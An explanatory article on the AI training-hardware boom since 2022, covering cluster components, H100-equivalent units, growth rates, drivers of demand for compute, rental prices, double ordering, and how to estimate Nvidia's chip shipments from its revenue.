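# The AI training-hardware boom since 2022: processors, networks, storage and the limits on supply

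## What a training cluster is made of and how its growth is measured

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of servers, which are full of chips for parallel arithmetic and joined by a fast network so that they can all work on one job. The market for this equipment was modest until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it is now among the largest investment programs in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put spending on AI chips and data centers close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Most public estimates of AI computing power originate with Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, so articles that give the same number usually amount to one piece of evidence. Articles that give different numbers may both be right, because they may be measuring different quantities.

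### One training run, from storage and back

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine what it outputs. The training data, mostly text that engineers have already cleaned and cut into short pieces, is kept in storage. Ordinary processors in the servers read a batch of it and pass it to the co-processors, or AI chips, which do the heavy arithmetic. Each chip computes the model's predictions for its share of the batch, compares them with the real text, and calculates the gradients, which are the small changes to each parameter that would have improved the predictions.

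The thousands of chips then combine their results over the network, since each has processed only a small part of the batch. They average their gradients, all update their parameters in the same way, and start the next batch. A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so chips that hold different parts of it must keep passing intermediate results to one another within each step. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 25 of them could just hold the parameters, with no memory left for the computation.

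This loop runs many thousands of times over weeks or months, and every chip waits for the slowest. One dead chip or bad cable can stop the whole job, and failures are frequent in a cluster with tens of thousands of parts. The chips therefore periodically save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, to storage. After a failure, engineers replace the broken machine and restart from the last checkpoint, losing any work done since. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up terabytes, so storage must handle large bursts of writes as well as supply a steady flow of training data.

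Anyone who estimates computing power by counting chips assumes that the network and storage keep up. When they don't, the chips, which are the most expensive part of the cluster, sit idle.

### Server, cluster, data center

A training cluster is built from AI servers. A common one, Nvidia's DGX H100, holds eight H100 chips, two main processors, ordinary memory, some local flash storage, and network cards that connect it to the rest of the cluster. Because of these other parts, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,275 watts of server power for each H100, although the chip itself is rated at 700 watts. Each AI chip also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the computing part and feeds it data quickly. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

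Newer systems are bigger. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips connected by links so fast that the chips act as one machine. Engineers call those links the scale-up network. The scale-out network is the slower one that joins such machines across a building.

A cluster is a set of servers on one network, while a data center is a physical site, so one does not always correspond to the other. Epoch AI counts any group of nearby buildings (less than about 10 km apart) that run AI hardware under a shared owner or operator as one AI data center, whether or not a network connects them. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a site may run many jobs side by side or serve several users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is narrower, counting only systems on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training and have at least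 1% of the performance of the leading system of their day. The size of a site is best read as an upper limit on the training run that could happen there, and is a poor guide to the run that is happening.

### Who designs, makes, buys and rents the equipment

| Role | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Design AI chips | Nvidia, Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD, Huawei (Ascend) |
| Fabricate and package them | TSMC in Taiwan; a separate Chinese chain for Huawei |
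| Make HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Make the most advanced chip-printing machines | ASML in the Netherlands |
| Assemble servers | Dell, Supermicro and others |
| Make network equipment | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista |
| Make flash and disk storage | Samsung, Kioxia, Seagate, Western Digital |
| Buy and own most AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Mainly rent out AI chips | CoreWeave and other "neoclouds" |
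| Mainly rent them | OpenAI, Anthropic |

Several companies play more than one role. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of their computing power, but it owns no chip factory. TSMC fabricates Nvidia's chips and joins them to HBM, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS). Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centers and obtains them through Broadcom. Epoch AI (2026) expects Broadcom to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, but in far smaller numbers than Google or Amazon.

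The five big buyers in the table are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Together they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many of the best-known AI developers own almost no computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center owned by a direct competitor, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The same chips can correctly be attributed to either their owner or their renter, so adding the two totals counts many chips twice. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by leaving out tenants when it has already counted the operator. It also counts an NVL72 rack as 72 chips rather than one machine.

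### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster. People often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, the training would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. No real run sustains peak speed. At a third of it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the training would take three months.

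A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits in each number is halved. Pilz and colleagues put the speed of Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, the format used in the last paragraph, its speed is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Because such figures are hard to grasp, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPU v7 works out to about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. By the ratios in the database's sales estimates, an Nvidia B200 counts as 2.5, the older A100 as 0.32, and the H20, a cut-down model for the Chinese market, as 0.15.

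Counts of chips and counts of H100e can therefore differ widely. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold roughly 20 million AI chips, with a total computing power of roughly 20 million H100e. The two totals match only because many chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger ones, and there is no reason to expect them to match next year.

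H100e compares chips by their rated arithmetic speed. It ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter more for some work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents is inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, but training also strains memory and networks, so H100e is only a rough guide for training too.

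Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, so it covers more than chips. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, to cost $58 billion at its full planned size of 1.82 million H100e, or about $32,000 per H100e. Nvidia's B300 chip provides 2.5 H100e for an estimated $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100e. If the site used only B300s, nearly half of its cost would be for things other than chips.

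Lead time, the wait between ordering something and being able to use it, varies greatly between parts of the same cluster. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for construction. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter service one and a half to six months after the seller records the sale. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported installing "within weeks".

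### Doubling times

Analysts describe growth either as a yearly multiple or as a doubling time, and it helps to be able to switch between them. A quantity that grows *g* times a year has grown by a factor of *g*^*t* after *t* years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 2 / ln *g*, and in months:

**doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g***

Growth of 3.3 times a year corresponds to a doubling time of 8.318 / ln 3.3 = 8.318 / 1.194 = 7.0 months, where 8.318 is 12 ln 2. For growth of 2.5 times a year, the doubling time is 8.318 / 0.916 = 9.1 months. A doubling time of *T* months corresponds to an annual growth factor of *g* = 2^(12/*T*).

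Both examples are Epoch AI estimates of annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The 3.3 figure covers the whole period since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The 2.5 figure starts in 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold. For a forecast made now, the later period is the better starting point. The choice matters because over three years 2.5 compounds to a factor of 16, and 3.3 to a factor of 36.

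The formula is simple, and most mistakes come from the growth rate put into it. A quantity that "grew by 250%" in a year is 3.5 times its earlier size, not 2.5 times, so its doubling time is under seven months, not nine. A single quarter is also a poor basis for a yearly rate. Broadcom's doubling in one quarter would annualize to sixteenfold growth, which nobody expects.

### Sales, stock and the largest cluster

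The remaining confusion is over what is doubling. Chips sold in a quarter are a flow. The installed stock is everything sold so far that is up and running. The largest single cluster is one place. At the end of 2025 these differed by more than a factor of 25:

| Quantity | End of 2025, H100e | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the fourth quarter | about 4 million | 2.5× a year since 2024 (doubling in 9 months) |
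| Total stock | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running | about 3× during 2025 (under 8 months) |
| Largest single site | 0.47 million | doubling in 7 months since August 2024 |

Fewer chips are running than have been sold because installation takes time. If it takes one quarter, the chips in service at the end of 2025 were those sold by September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the total was 12 million.

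The stock grew faster than sales because sales had been tiny before 2023, so the surge added new chips to a small base. The stock takes some years of steady sales growth to settle to the same rate as sales. It would also keep growing if sales were flat. If sales had stayed at 4 million H100e a quarter after 2025, the total sold would have risen from 20 million to 36 million within a year, growth of 1.8 times, and to 52 million a year later. Epoch AI ignores the retirement of old chips, which matters little while the stock triples every year but would start to matter if sales were flat.

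The largest site can grow at a different rate from the world's total stock, because a company can set a record by putting in one place chips that it would otherwise have spread across several. At the end of 2025 the largest site, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 3% to 4% of the world's working stock. The ranking changes quickly. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, the electrical capacity for computing equipment, at 1,037 megawatts, with Colossus 2 second at 946. In Epoch AI's newer figures, Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e. New Carlisle is second by power but third by computing power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than the newest Nvidia chips.

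The total stock matters for how many people and companies can use AI at once, while the largest cluster is the better guide to the biggest model that somebody could train in one place. A developer's fleet differs from both. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than three times the capacity of the largest site, and it used about half of its computing power that year to serve customers.

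Growth figures are also easy to misread. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Chip sales have doubled every nine months since 2024. The two estimates cover different quantities, years and number formats, so neither confirms the other.

A forecaster who understands these quantities can work through the rest in order. The first step is to ask who wants the hardware and why. The next is to estimate how many chips their spending will buy, convert that number to H100e, and add the network and storage the chips need. The forecaster then identifies the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage currently limits how much computing power can be added, and checks whether power and buildings will be ready when the chips arrive and whether the buyers can keep paying. The last step is to convert the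 hardware into training compute, allow for better algorithms, and draw some conclusions about what the models will be able to do.

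## Why demand for training hardware rose so sharply

Demand for AI chips is easier to judge in parts than as a single total, because the parts have different causes and could shrink for different reasons. The simplest split is between the leading model developers and everyone else. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Adding OpenAI's 1.74 million brings the total to 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the 12–16 million H100e then running. The Google and Meta figures are the least certain, because outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's fleet each lab gets. The remaining chips served smaller developers, other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products.

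An AI developer uses its compute for final training runs (the ones that produce the models it releases), experiments, and inference. The boom started with the final training runs.

### Scaling laws and the return on a larger run

Before 2020, a company thinking about a training run ten times larger than its last one had little idea what the money would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and plotted each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, against the compute used in training. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to a straight line:

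**loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)**

Here *C* is training compute, divided sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, an 11% cut.

These are steeply diminishing returns, but a company could estimate them in advance by training small models and extrapolating their losses to a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. The law predicts only loss, so companies that relied on it were also betting that lower loss would lead to abilities people would pay for.

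In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), so compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND* for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that developers with more compute should increase *N* and *D* in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of the extra compute into bigger models. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data, which used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers could now get more from each operation, but they still had the same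 reason to buy more compute.

AI developers bought many more processors. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6 times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It has doubled every 5.2 months, for a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold.

Most of that growth came from higher spending. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.2-fold a year. The trends cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that budgets account for about three-quarters of the growth (measured in logarithms) and better chips for the rest.

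Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have also grown longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. If the total compute used in a run grows 5 times a year, the computing power of the cluster therefore has to grow only about 3.6 times (5 / 1.4). Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, a developer that wanted to stay on the 5-times trend would have to increase its computing power 5 times a year instead of 3.6, so its demand for hardware would grow faster.

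### ChatGPT and the race for capacity

Until late 2022, few people paid to use a language model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT. In 2023 its revenue reached an annualized $1 billion. Nvidia had just released the H100, and chip sales grew sixfold that year. Roman Chernin, co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, recalled in The Information that startups signed three- and four-year rental contracts without knowing if they would survive that long.

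Developers also have to buy compute early. Anthropic links its recent gains in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Developers therefore have to guess their revenue a year or more ahead when they order. A developer that orders too much may go bankrupt, and one that orders too little has to turn customers away or find capacity at the last minute.

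OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to buying compute. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described OpenAI in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* as signing with almost anyone who could supply it, including SoftBank Energy, which had never built a data center. Anthropic deliberately bought less than it thought it could use. Financial results have since supported Patel's account of the cost. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's amended share-sale filing, that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. The company wrote that this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It made up roughly half of Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure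 that quarter, which was nearly $10 billion according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand for computing power has grown faster than the world's chip sales. Since 2023, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. The two companies can keep outgrowing chip sales only while other users' share of the chips shrinks. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents, it grew about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt.

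### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI's 2024 bill is the most useful public example. Journalists who saw its investor documents reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $6.8 billion. The figures are approximate because the documents used projections for the last quarter.

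Final training runs accounted for a small part of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on training and research. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $400 million, or 8% of the total. The top of every range gives $1.2 billion, or 24%. Even after including OpenAI's other releases, Epoch AI concluded that most of the $5 billion went to experiments, including trial runs for GPT-4.5, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Estimates of a lab's hardware demand based only on its released models will therefore miss most of that demand.

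Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training a model and using it to answer customers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor the good ones. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as answering customers. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, released or announced from late 2024, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of the original training.

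The next table gives the share of compute used to serve paying and free users. The 2024 figure comes from the bill above, the 2025 figure from Epoch AI's estimate, and the Anthropic figure from calculations by Tom's Hardware based on the company's filing.

| Developer and period | Compute bill | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | about half |
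| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 34% |

OpenAI moved toward inference, while Anthropic moved away from it. Anthropic's bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. Serving paying customers accounted for $1.4 billion of the increase and serving free users for about $0.5 billion. The remaining $4.7 billion, over 70% of the growth, went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models.

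These shares show how the companies allocated compute, not how much their customers wanted. Anthropic stated in its filing that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips. The research and development share also includes some inference, because it counts the cost of running finished models for internal work, such as Anthropic's engineers using Claude to write code. Such use may be growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

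Agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, use far more compute than chatbots. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its coding agent, Codex, accounted for 63.3% of its business users' tokens, although only 17.3% of those users used it. Among individual users, 0.7% used Codex, and it accounted for 16.5% of the tokens, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The average individual Codex user therefore used about 28 times as many tokens on it as the average individual user used on everything else. If agents reach a few percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, they could use more compute than all the chatting.

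S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) described training as the main use of AI data centers today and expected inference to dominate by the end of the decade. That forecast is reasonable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was using much more than half of its own compute to serve users, though OpenAI's figures fit the common claim that inference already dominates better than Anthropic's do.

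### Why cheaper AI did not reduce demand

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If people had wanted a fixed amount of AI, demand for chips would have collapsed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributed the rise in demand to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

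The paradox depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose a developer halves both the compute needed for a task and the price. If customers then run 1.5 times as many tasks, total compute falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its old level. If they run three times as many, it rises to 1.5 times its old level. If the number of tasks varies as *c*^(−*ε*), where *c* is the compute per task and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand, then total compute varies as *c*^(1−*ε*). Total compute therefore rises with efficiency only when *ε* is above 1. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. If compute per task fell equally, customers would need to run 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many tasks to keep the same number of chips in use.

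Lower prices explain only part of the rise in demand, because the models also improved and people found new uses for them. You and Bye link the 2026 surge in revenue to coding agents crossing a threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Customers started paying for work that they couldn't have bought at any price a year earlier. If models stopped improving, people would gradually run out of new uses, and whether further efficiency gains raised or lowered demand would depend only on its price elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

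Some companies have started sending more of their work to cheaper models after their AI bills grew out of control, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), which quoted the head of the software company SAP as saying that the best model isn't always necessary. A company that switches to a smaller model uses less compute per task, so its token count can rise while its demand for chips falls.

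### Rental prices, usage limits and revenue

Rental prices are the best measure of current demand, because renters are paying for chips now. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Patel put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building, the network and the staff. He took $2 an hour as the 2024 market rate and calculated that it would fall to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if newer chips were in unlimited supply. Instead, AI labs signed two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40. He argued that when buyers can't get enough new chips, an old one is worth whatever they can earn with it, and that an H100 earns more running a 2026 model than it did running GPT-4.

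*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also found that an H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. Its data came from the price tracker Silicon Data and from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, so only the Silicon Data figures are independent of him. The rental market is also thin. According to Patel, more than 98% of CoreWeave's capacity is on contracts of over three years, so prices for the small remainder can jump without much change in total demand. Even so, a chip gaining value in its third year is hard to explain without a real shortage.

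Usage limits are also evidence of strong demand. Anthropic tightened its limits on Claude at peak hours in 2026, and Google's chief executive said that the company was "supply constrained" despite adding capacity. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* said that AI companies would rather limit everyone's usage than raise prices. Limits at low prices overstate demand somewhat, since some of the customers who hit them wouldn't pay more. Anthropic even lowered its prices, and competition may have forced it to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

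Despite the cuts, Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. A year earlier it was $1.4 billion. Growth may be slowing, since revenue had risen by about 144% in the second quarter. You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Among the 85,000 businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic has barely changed since July, at 45%, but existing customers are spending far more. As a group, those who paid Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

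### Double ordering

In a shortage, orders can grow much faster than needs. Suppose buyers need 1.5 million chips and the supplier can make only 1 million. If it divides them in proportion to orders, each buyer gets two-thirds of what it ordered. Next time, buyers order 1.5 times what they need to make up for the shortfall, so the supplier receives orders for 2.25 million and fills 44% of them. Buyers adjust again and order 3.4 million. Orders have now more than doubled, though buyers still need only 1.5 million. Once the supplier can make that many, buyers get all they need and cancel the rest. Orders can also exceed needs when buyers order the full amount from two suppliers and keep whichever delivery comes first.

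Something similar happened between 2020 and 2022. Carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic because they expected a slump, and chipmakers gave the production slots to others. When car sales recovered, factories had to park unfinished cars because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Chipmakers expanded, then discovered that customers had placed duplicate orders, and were left with excess capacity and large losses. This experience is one reason suppliers were slow to expand for AI. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether the AI demand is real.

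Rental prices and idle capacity are good ways to tell real demand from duplicate orders, since a duplicate order never turns into a chip that somebody pays to use. According to Patel, CoreWeave and Oracle had already sold nearly all the capacity they were about to switch on with Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of chips after the H100. SpaceXAI had spare capacity in the data centers it built for itself and rented it to Anthropic and Google. In a glut, it would have struggled to find tenants like these.

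Contract terms also help distinguish real demand from double ordering. Anthropic must pay Google about $121 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud capacity, regardless of how much it uses, unless the supplier breaks the contract. Its deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but after the first months of 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. A buyer that was double ordering would want the SpaceXAI terms, because binding contracts make double ordering expensive. Even with a binding contract, the buyer's forecast may be wrong, and many of the deliveries are still years away.

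Revenue per dollar of compute is the most informative figure to track over time, because hoarding would lower it. At Anthropic it rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, based on revenue of $17.0 billion and a compute bill of nearly $10 billion. The high price of short-term capacity may explain much of the drop. If the ratio keeps falling after Anthropic's cheaper long-term capacity arrives, that would suggest the company ordered too much.

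On this evidence, double ordering can explain little of the demand for chips already in use. None of these tests yet covers orders for delivery in 2028 and later.

### Common mistakes in estimating demand

- Using an old profit margin to turn revenue into compute. Patel estimated that if Anthropic added $60 billion of annual revenue, it would need $40 billion a year of compute to serve it, or 4 gigawatts at $10 billion each, based on margins in the press at the time. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. At that rate the same growth needs about $9 billion of compute, or under 1 gigawatt.
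- Adding up orders along the supply chain. Anthropic's contract for Google's TPUs, Google's order to Broadcom and Broadcom's order to TSMC can all refer to the same chips.
- Comparing the two labs' revenue directly. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, so Anthropic's figure is larger for the same sales.

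## Estimating how many AI chips are sold and how much computing power they add

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but seldom discloses how many chips it shipped, and most of its competitors disclose less. Analysts therefore estimate shipments from revenue. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and most of the error comes from the estimates of each chip model's price and the mix of models sold.

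### From revenue to H100-equivalents

The calculation for Nvidia in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the AI Chip Sales database, has five steps:

1. Take the revenue of Nvidia's data center division, which sells all its mainstream AI chips. Gaming cards and chips for cars belong to other divisions.
2. Remove networking, meaning the cables and switches that join chips together. This leaves compute revenue. A little of that comes from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware.
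3. Split the hardware revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. For the quarter to April 2025 they said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips.
5. Multiply each number by that model's H100e rating and add up the results.

If *R* is the hardware revenue, *s* a model's share of it, *p* its price and *h* its H100e rating, then:

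**computing power sold = *R* × (*s*₁*h*₁/*p*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂/*p*₂ + …)**

The formula uses price and rating only as the ratio *h*/*p*, the computing power per dollar. A forecaster who can estimate that ratio for a new chip doesn't need to estimate how many chips are sold.

Prices are hard to determine because Nvidia's flagship AI products have probably had no list price since 2020, and large customers negotiate. Patel's firm put a rack of 72 B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack's price counts as networking revenue, and other companies sell some of the remaining parts, so Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia collects $33,000 to $42,000 of compute revenue per B200. Dividing compute revenue by the full rack price from Patel's firm would undercount the chips by about a fifth.

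Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty by giving each doubtful input a range, drawing a random value from each range, computing the chip count, and repeating this many times. It reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. Most of its intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Nvidia's are narrower, and the estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 541,000 B300s, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. For Google's TPU v7, which had just entered production, the estimate was 51,000, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000.

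### Nvidia's quarter ended 25 October 2026

NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for this quarter, up 110% from a year earlier. Nearly $20 billion came from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The next step is to separate compute revenue from networking revenue. A year earlier, compute had brought in $43.0 billion of $51.2 billion, or 84%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking was growing 162% a year and compute 56%, so networking's share has probably risen since. This estimate assumes that compute was 82%, near the middle of the 80% to 85% that Epoch AI considers normal. Epoch AI's annual figures range more widely, from 75% in the year to January 2023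 to 89% in the year to January 2025, so a careful count should instead use the split in the chief financial officer's written commentary. Revenue from Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" accounting segment, $106 billion this quarter, cannot be used as compute revenue because it includes networking.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data center revenue | $107.6 billion |
| Compute, at 82% | $88.2 billion |
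| Hardware, at 97% of compute | $85.6 billion |
| Rubin hardware ($20 billion, with the same two deductions) | $15.9 billion |
| Blackwell hardware (the remainder) | $69.7 billion |
| B300s, at $43,000 each | 1.62 million chips |
| Blackwell computing power, at 2.5 H100e per chip | 4.05 million H100e |

The estimate simplifies by treating all Blackwell revenue as B300 sales. Counting any B200s would raise the total slightly, because a B200 has the same 8-bit speed and costs less. Nvidia also had strong demand for Vera processors sold on their own. These are ordinary server processors, so including their revenue makes the estimate too high.

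Rubin's contribution is harder to estimate because it has shipped for only one quarter and there is little price reporting. Computing power per dollar can stand in for the price. The B200 gave buyers about 1.8 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100. This estimate assumes that Rubin gives one to three times as much as the B300, with a central guess of two times. The B300 provides 58 H100e per million dollars, so at the central guess, $15.9 billion of Rubin comes to 1.85 million H100e, and Nvidia's total for the quarter is about 5.9 million.

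The range around that total can also be worked out by hand. The B300's price could plausibly be from $38,000 to $49,000, an error of about 13% either way. The error is perhaps 5% for the compute share and 16% for the guess about Rubin. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 21%. That gives a range of roughly 4.7 million to 7.1 million H100e sold by Nvidia.

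Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025 was 2.4 million, so the central figure implies growth of about 2.5 times in a year. Compute revenue roughly doubled over the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from customers spending more, and the rest from getting more computing power per dollar.

### Checking the count

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check such a model. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang was counting the two pieces of computing silicon in each Blackwell separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips.

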